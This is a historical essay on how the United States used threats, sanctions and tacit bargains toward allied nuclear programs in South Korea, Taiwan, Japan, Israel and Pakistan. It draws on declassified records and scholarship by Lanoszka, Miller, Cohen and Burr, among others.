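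Washington was weakening its commitment to defend Taiwan while it made these demands. President Nixon had visited Beijing in 1972, and the defense treaty with Taiwan would soon end. Taiwan had good reason to think it would lose American protection whatever it did about its nuclear program. Lanoszka points out that better relations with China gave Washington another reason to stop the program, since a Taiwanese bomb would have alarmed Beijing.

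Taiwan resumed weapons-related work in the 1980s. In 1987 the institute began building hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians could have separated plutonium. This broke the promises Taiwan had made in the 1970s. Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel and the institute's deputy director, was a CIA informant. In January 1988 the agency helped him and his family leave for the United States, where he provided detailed information about the program.

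Chiang Ching-kuo, by then Taiwan's president, died on 13 January, within days of Chang's departure. American officials quickly pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the program. Taiwan shut down the research reactor, stopped work on the hot cells and let the United States take back the heavy water that the reactor needed to run. Taiwan had broken earlier promises by resuming the work, but this time it lost the equipment it needed to make plutonium.

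### How much the threats mattered

Lanoszka accepts that alliances help to prevent nuclear programs, but he doubts that threatening to end an alliance is a good way to stop a program that has already started. He thinks economic and technological pressure works better because it raises the cost of the program without adding to the fear of abandonment that led to it. He also warns against treating South Korea and Taiwan as clear American successes, since both resumed suspicious nuclear work after giving in.

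The South Korean case supports Lanoszka's claim about which threats work. Washington's specific threats concerned reactor loans and technology, while on troops it mainly offered reassurance. But the economic and military ties were hard to separate. Sneider mentioned the security partnership in the same warning as the loans, and Park could hardly assume that a serious break with Washington would leave the alliance unharmed. Gerzhoy's theory explains this part of the bargain well. Lanoszka agrees that American coercion largely explains why South Korea gave up its early program, but he notes that South Korea was an easy target because its program was primitive and depended on foreign companies that Washington could also pressure.

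Taiwan fits Lanoszka's warning about relapse much better. The United States obtained promises in 1973, 1976 and 1977, but Taiwan was building the hot cells ten years later. Gerzhoy's theory also predicts this, because Washington could not promise lasting protection while it was ending the defense treaty. By 1988 the United States no longer had a treaty it could threaten to end. It finally succeeded that year because of an unusual combination of an informant inside the program, a change of president and Taiwan's remaining dependence on American arms and reactor fuel.

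Both governments remained interested in nuclear weapons after first backing down. The threats worked mainly by denying them materials and equipment, and the United States had to keep watching for new attempts. Korda (2018) similarly argues in *The only choice is both choices* that Washington should not rely on coercion or assurance alone.

The result also depended heavily on how much pressure would harm American interests, as the case of Japan shows. Japan bought about 90 percent of its imported uranium and enrichment services from the United States, and a 1972 agreement gave Washington a legal right to intervene in its reprocessing. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to Japan's new reprocessing plant at Tokai. A memorandum for the national security adviser warned that stopping it would cause "bitter resentment" and could damage Japanese support for the NPT. Lanoszka adds that the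 two economies were too closely linked for serious sanctions to be realistic. In September 1977 the two governments agreed to let Tokai operate for a two-year trial.

Washington allowed Japan to reprocess in the same year that it made Taiwan close its laboratory, although both governments were friendly and depended on the United States for nuclear fuel. Japan's open civilian program was less suspicious than Taiwan's secret work, which explains some of the difference. But Japan also had much more power to resist, and American leverage over it was harder to use.

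### Programs that never began

South Korea and Taiwan each started a program and then came under pressure. American threats may have had a larger effect on governments that never started one. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tests this idea with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

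Miller argues that American policy changed in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to states seeking the means to make bombs. Governments could previously have reasonably hoped that Washington would overlook their programs, but those that relied on American trade, aid or protection now had to expect a heavy penalty. Miller finds that these states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, while sanctions did little to stop programs already under way. In a doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation*, Miller (2014) goes further and attributes most of the fall in new programs to this deterrent effect.

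This produces a selection effect, in which the cases researchers can observe are not typical of all the cases that matter. Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, 15 of them heavily dependent on the United States and five not. If they expect no punishment, all 20 start programs. Once sanctions become a credible threat, the 15 dependent governments don't start. The other five go ahead, Washington sanctions all of them, and one gives up. The threat and the sanctions together have reduced the number of programs from 20 to four. But a researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would count one success in five, missing 15 of the 16 successes because those governments were never sanctioned.

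Fuhrmann, discussing Miller's later book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), notes that imposed sanctions stopped an existing program in only three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. He compares sanctions to speeding fines, which should be judged partly by how many people they deter from speeding. South Korea and Taiwan were exceptions because they had started their programs before the threat was credible. They had underestimated the penalty, so it could still change their minds when it came.

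A table of weapons programs in Lanoszka's book offers a rough check on Miller's argument. It lists ten countries as starting their first programs in the 1960s and 1970s. Five of them were aligned with the United States at the time: Taiwan, Argentina, South Africa, Pakistan and Iran. Only three countries (Algeria, Romania and Syria) started a first program after 1980, and none was an American ally or partner. Some of the dates are disputed. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, for example, says Iran and Iraq started after 1980, while the table dates both to 1976. But by either dating, no country that depended heavily on the United States started its first program after 1980.

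That pattern fits Miller's explanation, but at about the same time more states had joined the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had made equipment harder to buy. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that these changes are difficult to separate from the effect of American sanctions. Nobody can observe how many governments would have started programs without the threat. Taiwan is also a problem for the theory, because it resumed weapons-related work in 1987, when it still depended on the United States and knew from experience how Washington would react.

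Andrew Coe, also writing in the roundtable, questions Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. He argues that a reward for stopping should have the same effect as a penalty for continuing, if it is large enough and the government believes it will get the reward only by stopping. In Coe's view, American rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get them anyway. South Korea's case supports his point, since Seoul gave up the French plant in return for continued American support as well as to avoid punishment.

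The United States has had little recent opportunity to test the threat against a friendly government. Highsmith (2023) notes in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested in 1998. This may mean that deterrence works or that few partners have wanted a bomb.

### Abandonment fears today

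More recent evidence comes from asking people in allied countries how they would react if the United States withdrew its protection. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy experts and officials from 16 European NATO countries answered a survey on whether their country should acquire nuclear weapons. They rated their support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), first in general and then in four hypothetical situations.

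| Situation | Average support, out of 5 | Increase over starting level |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 | – |
| Their country doubles defense spending | 2.06 | 8% |
| Washington threatens not to defend them unless they spend more | 2.18 | 15% |
| Washington refuses to defend them or withdraws its troops, whatever they do | 2.35 | 24% |

Support for nuclear weapons rose most when respondents could do nothing to keep American protection. This fits Gerzhoy's claim that a threat should come with a promise, and Lanoszka's view that troop withdrawals are dangerous. But the changes were small, and most respondents still opposed nuclear weapons even if the United States refused to defend them. Nearly half said the American alliance was the main reason their government was not seeking a bomb.

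The survey does not test Gerzhoy's theory directly, because it asked about an American threat to leave over defense spending, not over a nuclear program already under way. The sample was also small and not representative, and some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in nuclear weapons to discourage Washington from leaving. In a similar survey of South Korean elites, 53 percent opposed nuclear weapons, but a majority said they would support them if a return to an "America First" policy led Washington to pull back from its allies.

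American opposition to allied nuclear weapons has become less firm. For *Friendly Proliferation*, a study published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 experts, 40 of whom said that people in their circles frequently discussed the idea of allies acquiring nuclear weapons. Most American experts still oppose it, but some have become more open to it over the past five to ten years. An ally that thinks Washington might eventually accept its nuclear program has less reason to fear punishment.

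The United States has also lost some of the leverage it used in the 1970s. Miller (2024) notes that the US position in the civilian nuclear market has declined, which makes it harder to use reactor technology and fuel to influence other governments. South Korea now builds and exports its own power reactors, so a threat to block financing for a plant like Kori 2 would have less force now.

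## Secret understandings: Israel's undeclared weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy threatened to reduce American support for Israel unless it opened its reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, to American scientists. Israel let the scientists in but hid the most important part of the site, and by June 1967 it had assembled its first nuclear devices. In 1969, President Nixon stopped trying to end the program and agreed to tolerate it as long as Israel kept it secret.

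### Kennedy's demand over Dimona

Israel began building the Dimona complex in 1958 with French help. American diplomats noticed the site from a helicopter in early 1960, and their Israeli escort told them it was a textile factory, according to CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026). American intelligence identified it as a reactor late that year. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told Israel's parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research.

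In January 1963 Kennedy received an intelligence estimate that Israel's Dimona reactor could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. In April he asked Israel to accept American inspections every six months. With longer gaps between visits, Israel could have removed fuel early, when the plutonium in it was best suited to weapons, without the Americans noticing.

The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified letters that followed. Ben-Gurion avoided the request and asked for a security guarantee. Kennedy would not give one because he thought openly favoring Israel would damage American relations with the Arab states. Kennedy therefore made his threat without the reassurance that Gerzhoy considers essential.

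Kennedy wrote to Ben-Gurion on 15 June that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so Kennedy sent a nearly identical one to his successor, Levi Eshkol, on 5 July. Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer. He agreed to regular visits but did not commit to two a year.

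Kennedy had no legal basis for his demand, because the NPT did not exist yet and the United States had not supplied the reactor. He also had less leverage than Ford later had over South Korea, since Israel had no American defense treaty to lose and bought its main weapons from France.

### Why the visits could not settle the question

American scientists visited Dimona in 1961 and 1962, and then about once a year from 1964 to 1969. The reactor could serve either research or weapons, so the best evidence of a weapons program would have been a plant for separating plutonium from the used fuel. Israel was building one underground, six stories deep. The French company Saint-Gobain supplied the plant under a separate contract and continued the work after the French government officially ended its own involvement in 1960.

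Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. CNN, citing a 2024 Israeli documentary, reports that they walled off the elevator to the underground plant. Eshkol allowed only one day for the 1965 visit, although American officials had asked for two. The visitors could not check Israel's records of its nuclear material, as inspectors do under ordinary safeguards. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which provided the inspectors, had warned in 1963 that such visits could not show whether the material was going to weapons.

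*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) compares the inspectors' reports with what historians now know about the program.

| Year | What the American team reported | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | No near-term possibility of a weapons program | Completed the separation plant |
| 1966 | A "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the last visit | Began producing weapons-grade plutonium |
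| 1967 | No separation plant, finished or under construction | Assembled two or three devices before the June war |

The visits also misled Washington about how much warning it would have. Israel had almost finished its separation plant, but the 1964 team thought it still had to build one and would therefore need two or three years to make a bomb after deciding to do so.

In December 1960 an American intelligence committee listed a plutonium separation plant at Dimona, but later estimates omitted it, and historians do not know why. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished the plant or soon would, and that it could assemble weapons within six to eight weeks. The bureau's head doubted the timing but wanted the next inspectors to investigate. The team that visited Dimona in April found nothing, and it is unclear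 whether its members knew of the report.

Israel's deception was only part of the problem. After the last visit, in July 1969, American participants complained that their own government was not prepared to support a real inspection in which they could ask the relevant questions.

### The policy review of 1969

By late 1968 the United States had much more leverage. France had stopped selling warplanes to Israel after the 1967 war, and Israel wanted to buy 50 American F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried to make the sale conditional on Israel joining the NPT. He also asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, to clarify Israel's promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East.

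Warnke argued that a country introduced a nuclear weapon as soon as it possessed all the parts. Rabin replied that only a test or a public declaration would count. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build an arsenal without breaking its promise. President Johnson told Warnke not to press the issue, and the two governments completed the sale without agreeing on a definition.

Warnke stayed on for a few weeks under Nixon. On 15 February 1969 he urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to press Israel hard to stop its nuclear and missile work, and Laird took up the cause. On 11 April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a secret review, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). He excluded the government's arms control agency, perhaps because its director might have sided with Laird. Burr and Cohen (2014) published the order and the agencies' response.

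The State Department and the Pentagon both wanted Israel to sign the NPT and privately promise not to produce nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how hard to push. The State Department preferred to start with persuasion and threaten to withhold arms only if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to make tougher demands from the start. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, doubted that limited pressure would work. He thought that only an open confrontation might succeed, and that it would cause a major political fight in the United States.

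Senior officials discussed a compromise on 26 June. David Packard, Laird's deputy, suggested that Washington could tolerate a secret Israeli research program if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, a CIA representative said that Israel already had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads.

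The officials then planned to approach Rabin in two steps. Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, would first ask for assurances without openly threatening to withhold the Phantoms. If Rabin evaded their questions, they would tell him that future arms sales were in doubt. On 14 July Packard warned Laird that a failure to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it.

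Nixon ruled out using the jets. On 16 July Kissinger told Richardson that the president was "leery" of the idea. In a draft memorandum to Nixon from about 19 July, Kissinger still thought the jets might be useful, but he also wrote that keeping Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming "an established international fact" might be close to what Washington really wanted.

Packard and Richardson met Rabin on 29 July. They asked for progress on the NPT, a promise not to possess nuclear weapons, and a three-year delay in producing or deploying Israel's Jericho missile. Rabin gave no substantive answer. The two Americans refused his request to receive the Phantoms a month early, but they could not threaten to stop the sale.

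### The meeting with Golda Meir

Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. Nixon later said he had dictated a record of the conversation, but historians have found none in either country's archives. Even Kissinger seems to have known only part of what they agreed.

Documents from the following months show part of the outcome. Kissinger noted that Nixon had told Meir he mainly wanted Israel not to test a nuclear weapon or introduce one visibly. Rabin then answered the July questions, saying that Israel would "not become a nuclear power", would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972 and would leave the decision on the NPT to its next government. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording.

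Kissinger advised Nixon to accept Rabin's answers. In November he explained that they would give the administration a reason on its internal record to stop pressing Israel. On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of what Nixon and Meir had discussed, Israel did not intend to sign the NPT.

Cohen and Burr (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*, infer that Meir probably acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that Israel could already make nuclear weapons. If so, it would have been pointless for Nixon to demand a promise of non-possession, and he fell back on Rabin's definition. Both governments' later conduct fits this account well, but no known document records what Nixon promised in return.

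Nixon's reasons are also uncertain, though he and Kissinger had doubts about nonproliferation before the review began. Kissinger had told two aides that any country with major security problems would try to get a bomb and that the United States should not interfere. In February 1969 the White House forbade officials to plan any pressure on other countries to join the NPT. Nixon's decision on Israel therefore fit his wider policy at the time and may not have been a special favor.

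### What the bargain required of Washington

Under the resulting policy, known as opacity, Israel has nuclear weapons but does not test them or acknowledge having them. Israel kept both its weapons program and its supply of American arms. Nixon avoided a confrontation with Israel and its American supporters, and could still publicly back the NPT. Kissinger also saw some security benefit in secrecy. He thought public knowledge of an Israeli bomb would be almost as dangerous as the bomb itself, and State Department officials had warned that it could encourage Arab states to seek their own.

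Washington had to give up its visits to Dimona and stop pressing Israel to sign the NPT. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) shows that the White House ended the visits without telling lower-level officials. One of them was still trying to arrange a visit in June 1970.

The secrecy extended to Congress. In 1974 American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. When a congressman asked the State Department about the program in 1975, officials refused to endorse that conclusion, even in a classified hearing. They feared that a leaked statement would be taken as fact and cause political trouble in the Middle East and among American allies.

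Nixon had more leverage than Kennedy but used less of it. He decided not to withhold the Phantoms, so officials never found out what that pressure could have achieved. It might not have ended the program. South Korea gave up a plant it had not yet built, whereas Israel would have had to give up finished devices that its leaders saw as protection against another Holocaust. The pressure might have won a narrower concession, such as a delay in deploying missiles.

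### The flash of 1979 and the sanctions laws

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly blocks the light of the fireball. American intelligence agencies believed that Israel had tested a bomb with South African logistical help, according to Dilawar's *The Only Mystery About Israel’s Nukes Is When They Might Be Used*, which cites researchers at the Federation of American Scientists.

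President Carter appointed a panel of scientists, who concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. They suggested that a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and reflected sunlight into its sensors. But Carter had written in his diary that February that his own scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. Neither Israel nor the United States has confirmed a test, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

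An Israeli test would have broken the central promise of the 1969 understanding. It would also have fallen under a 1977 US law that cut off aid to countries that tested a nuclear device. The panel's finding spared Carter from choosing between enforcing that law against Israel and openly setting it aside.

Other American laws from 1976 and 1977 penalize trade in enrichment and reprocessing equipment, but only if the president determines that a country has engaged in it. No president has made that determination about Israel, so none has had to waive the penalties, as presidents later did for Pakistan. The laws probably do not make American aid to Israel illegal, though critics often argue that they do, because the trade provisions cover transfers from August 1977 onward and Israel received its French separation plant in the 1960s. Still, official silence helps presidents avoid the question.

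### Similar deals with South Africa and Pakistan

In *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (2014), the political scientist Or Rabinowitz argues that the 1969 understanding with Israel was the first of three Cold War deals in which Washington tolerated a friendly state's nuclear program as long as the state did not test a weapon. The other two were with South Africa and Pakistan. She disputes the usual view among historians that the 1969 understanding was a unique favor to Israel.

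In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Under pressure from the United States and other governments, South Africa promised not to test, then built six bombs in secret. Rabinowitz finds that the Reagan administration, which wanted South African help against Soviet influence in the region, settled for South Africa not testing its weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT in 1991.

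Pakistan made its deal with the Reagan administration in 1981, when Washington needed its help to arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. Throughout the 1980s, Pakistan kept its promise not to test a nuclear weapon. It tested in 1998, after the Soviet withdrawal had made Pakistan less important to Washington, American aid had stopped, and India had tested.

A promise not to test limited Israel more than South Africa. South Africa lost little technically, because it used a simple uranium design that engineers could trust without a full test. The United States had dropped a bomb of this general type on Hiroshima without testing it first. Israel's plutonium weapons needed a more complex design, and a state that cannot test will find it harder to develop advanced warheads such as hydrogen bombs.

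Washington had similar reasons for wanting Israel, Pakistan and South Africa not to test nuclear weapons. A test is hard to hide, so it puts pressure on neighboring states to respond and on the president to enforce American law. Rabinowitz's comparison also weakens the idea that Israel's influence in American politics alone explains the 1969 bargain. Pakistan and apartheid South Africa had much less support in Congress, but both had something Washington wanted during the Cold War.

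### Official silence in 2026

The United States still does not acknowledge Israel's nuclear weapons. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimated in November 2026 that Israel had about 90 warheads, the same number as in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. They also noted new construction at Dimona, though its purpose is unconfirmed.

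The war with Iran has led to an unusual challenge in Congress. In March 2026 Representative Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, asked the State Department's top arms control official about Israel's nuclear capabilities, and the official said he could not answer. On 4 May Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask what weapons Israel had, when it might use them and which rules prevented American officials from discussing the subject (Office of Congressman Castro, 2026). The State Department told them to ask the Israeli government.

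Rubio was more forthcoming at a hearing in June, where he said that "most of the world" believes Israel has nuclear weapons, but that neither government has acknowledged them and American foreign policy does not address the issue in that way. Castro said in November that he would keep seeking an answer, including by using the majority's powers in the next Congress, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026).

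Castro argues that it is reckless for the United States to fight alongside Israel without knowing when Israel might use nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an open Israeli declaration could push other countries in the region to seek nuclear weapons. But his argument does not rule out the administration briefing Congress in secret, and Rubio offered in June to answer more questions in a classified session.

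Castro and his colleagues also offered to change the law if official disclosure would trigger nonproliferation penalties, citing the exemptions that the United States had given India and Pakistan. Losing aid may soon matter less to Israel. CNN reported that President Trump said in November that Israel no longer needed American military aid, worth almost $4 billion, and that the United States might stop paying it when the year ends.

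## Sanctions laws and presidential waivers: Pakistan, 1979 to 2001

Presidents avoided applying American sanctions laws to Israel by never making the finding that would trigger them. But President Carter's administration made such a finding about Pakistan in April 1979 and stopped American aid. After that, a president who wanted to help Pakistan had to waive a law or sign a statement about its nuclear program. Declassified records show what American intelligence was reporting when presidents made many of these decisions.

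### Four laws and their exits

Each of the four main laws is named after a member of Congress. An event such as a nuclear test or a smuggling attempt triggers the law, but the penalty applies only after the president judges the evidence and makes a formal finding. Most of the laws let the president waive the penalty on stated grounds. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway, 2000) summarizes the laws, and the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* contains their current wording.

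| Law | Trigger | Penalty | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment, 1976 | A finding that a country traded in enrichment equipment or technology outside IAEA safeguards | Loss of most economic and military aid | A waiver with strict conditions; from 1981, a much easier one for Pakistan alone |
| Glenn amendment, 1977, tightened in 1994 | A finding that a non-nuclear-weapon state exploded a nuclear device (another clause covers reprocessing trade) | Loss of aid, arms sales, government credit, American bank loans to the government and some exports; American opposition to loans from bodies such as the World Bank | A delay of up to 30 days while Congress is in session; a waiver only if Congress votes to allow it |
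| Solarz amendment, 1985 | A finding that a country, or someone acting for it, illegally exported bomb-making goods from the United States, or tried to | Loss of economic and military aid | A certification that ending aid would seriously harm nonproliferation or endanger the "common defense and security"; Congress has 30 days to overturn it |
| Pressler amendment, 1985, Pakistan only | No certification that year that Pakistan has no nuclear device and that aid will significantly reduce the risk of its having one | Loss of most aid and arms transfers | None until 1998 |

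Under the Symington, Glenn and Solarz amendments, aid continues until the president makes a finding against the recipient. The Pressler amendment reversed this for Pakistan by stopping aid unless the president signed a certification, so the president could no longer keep aid flowing by doing nothing.

The Symington amendment's ordinary waiver required the president to certify that he had "reliable assurances" that the country would not develop nuclear weapons. Congress dropped that condition from the special waiver for Pakistan, which required the president only to determine that aid was in the "national interest". He could do so even if Pakistan was developing nuclear weapons.

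### From the cut-off to the first waiver

*Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001) reports that the Carter administration stopped aid to Pakistan after receiving what it considered incontrovertible evidence that the country was secretly building an enrichment plant. The plant was at Kahuta, near Islamabad, where A.Q. Khan was using his stolen centrifuge designs.

The cut-off did not stop Pakistan's enrichment program. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* includes a State Department cable from June 1979 that describes American policy as having "reached a dead end". Officials no longer expected to reverse the program. They hoped to keep Pakistan from testing a bomb or passing the technology to others, and were considering lifting the sanctions in return. The administration asked other Western donors to help pressure Pakistan but found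 little support.

American officials were therefore already considering settling for a Pakistani promise not to test a nuclear device when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion made Pakistan much more valuable to the United States, because the country was the main route for sending weapons to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being". Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which its military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts".

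President Reagan offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years, split about equally between economic and military aid, and agreed to sell it 40 F-16 fighters. Congress passed the special Symington waiver in December 1981 and set it to expire on 30 September 1987. Aid would still stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear bomb.

In March 1981 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that "Pakistan will not give up this program." In June it judged Pakistan "probably capable of producing a workable device", although Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough uranium for a test before 1983. These assessments did not conflict with the new waiver, which required no statement from Reagan about Pakistan's program.

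### Reagan's red lines

In the spring of 1982, American officials discovered that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for nuclear bombs. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia that July. Zia denied everything. Walters concluded that Zia was either badly informed or a "superb and patriotic liar".

Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan on 26 November that there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". The options he presented included cutting off aid, but he warned that good relations with Pakistan were a major strategic interest during the Afghan war. Reagan met Zia at the White House on 7 December and, according to the National Security Archive, set four limits. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards or reprocess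 fuel outside them.

These red lines left out enrichment, which was Pakistan's main route to a bomb. Reagan added it only in 1984. The Express Tribune (2015) quotes his letter to Zia of 12 September 1984, in which he welcomed an assurance that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent. Even that limit allowed Pakistan to do most of the enrichment work needed for bomb material.

Officials also disagreed about whether to use arms sales as leverage. In November 1982, Pakistan was insisting that its F-16s come with an advanced radar warning receiver. The CIA's deputy director opposed this because Pakistan would probably share the technology with China. Shultz wanted to provide it, and an official at the CIA's National Intelligence Council argued that refusing would be a "serious blow" to nonproliferation because arms sales gave Washington its access to Zia. Pakistan got the receiver.

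In June 1984 customs agents arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to buy nuclear weapons technology in the United States. An official at the government's arms control agency believed that the State Department might have influenced the outcome of the trial to protect relations with Pakistan, according to *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015). The department's lawyers denied it.

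### The certifications and the Pervez case

Congress passed the Solarz and Pressler amendments in the same act in August 1985. Senator John Glenn had wanted to require the president to certify that Pakistan was not developing a nuclear weapon, which Reagan could not credibly have done after Shultz's memorandum. The White House supported Senator Larry Pressler's version, which required the president to certify only that Pakistan did not possess a device and that aid reduced the risk of its acquiring one.

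In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, told the White House that Zia had "lied to us again." Pakistan was enriching uranium well above 5 percent, to levels that could provide material for one or more bombs. Adelman wanted to give Zia a "stark choice" between American aid and the enrichment program. A State Department briefing book in July stated that Kahuta could make enough material for several bombs a year at full capacity, but that Pakistan "does not possess a device."

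Reagan certified Pakistan that October. The following week, the newspaper article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence reports of dramatic progress toward a weapon. Both the certification and the reports could have been accurate, because a country can have bomb material and components without having assembled a device. Congress rewrote the Glenn amendment in 1994 to cover devices "whether assembled or disassembled". The other half of the certification, that aid would significantly reduce the risk, was harder to defend because Pakistan had come much closer to a bomb during five years of aid.

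In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian. He had tried to buy maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges, and beryllium, which bomb designers use in the component that starts the chain reaction. He had also tried to bribe a customs official for an export license. Inam ul-Haq, a retired brigadier who ran a front company for Khan's network, left the United States just before agents could arrest him. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the case with government records and trial exhibits.

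Within days Norman Wulf, an official at the arms control agency, concluded that the case probably met the conditions of the Solarz amendment, because Pervez had attempted an illegal export on Pakistan's behalf and the steel would contribute significantly to making a bomb. State Department lawyers wanted to see documents that Canadian police had seized, and suggested that the president might wait for the trial. Representative Stephen Solarz, who had written the amendment, replied that Congress meant the president to act once the evidence made a violation more likely than not. But the amendment set no deadline, so aid could continue while the lawyers deliberated.

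In August Michael Armacost, an under secretary of state, told Zia that American intelligence showed uranium enrichment at Kahuta "above 90" percent, which is weapons-grade. Zia answered that Washington would have to accept his word that Pakistan was keeping to 5 percent.

The Symington waiver expired on 30 September 1987, and the United States stopped making new aid commitments. Adelman urged Reagan to delay the Pressler certification and keep up the pressure, while Shultz advised him to sign. On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. The same day, Reagan told Congress that he had concluded Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device." Five days later Congress renewed the Symington waiver until April 1990.

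Reagan still had to decide on the Solarz amendment. On 29 December Morton Abramowitz, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote that Pakistan's smuggling network could not exist without "government approval, protection, and funding". The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the department nevertheless recommended continuing aid. On 15 January 1988 Reagan invoked the amendment and simultaneously waived its penalty. According to Dawn, which interviewed the former CIA analyst Richard Barlow, no president has invoked the amendment since.

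### The refusal of 1990

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. American aid to Pakistan continued at first, while Pakistan was still supporting the fighters against the Soviet-backed government in Kabul. Reagan's last certification, in November 1988, had cleared the way for $621 million in aid for fiscal year 1990, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Bush Should Tell Pakistan's Bhutto*. President George H.W. Bush repeated the statutory wording on 5 October 1989, in his *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*. American officials later said they had known by then that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the red lines.

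Bush used the Symington waiver again in March 1990. That October he could not make the Pressler certification, and most aid stopped. By then American intelligence had concluded that Pakistan had made bomb cores, the shaped pieces of uranium metal at the center of a weapon. The Soviet army had also left Afghanistan, so Washington had less reason to give Pakistan the benefit of the doubt. Aid continued for 20 months after the Soviet withdrawal, which suggests that the new evidence mattered, but the available records do not show whether Bush would have certified if the Soviet army had still been fighting.

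A summary of a British diplomatic record, *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), describes later talks in Islamabad with Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official. Pakistan said it had met American conditions on producing highly enriched uranium and turning it into metal. It refused to destroy its existing cores, citing domestic politics. Bartholomew welcomed the steps but said the president could not possibly certify Pakistan while it had the cores.

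The cut-off also left 28 F-16s undelivered, as Pressler (1995) told the Senate. Pakistan had paid about $658 million for them. In February 1996 Congress restricted the amendment to military aid and released other equipment that Pakistan had ordered before October 1990, but kept the ban on the F-16s. The same law allowed the president to excuse Pakistan from paying storage costs for undelivered equipment. In December 1998 the United States agreed to settle the dispute with about $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods, including wheat.

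### Sanctions in 1998, waivers in 2001

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. American officials urged Pakistan not to test, and offered to release the F-16s and seek repeal of the Pressler amendment. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. President Clinton imposed the Glenn sanctions on Pakistan that day, having already imposed them on India. Both governments had announced their tests, so there was no intelligence to dispute. Clinton could not waive the penalties unless Congress authorized it.

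Most American aid to Pakistan had already ended, so the new restrictions on loans and credit mattered more. The United States and the other members of the Group of Eight agreed to postpone international loans for anything other than basic human needs. According to Grimmett, the US International Trade Commission later found that the sanctions had little overall effect on India but seemed to hurt Pakistan more, though the commission could not fully separate their effects from those of other economic problems.

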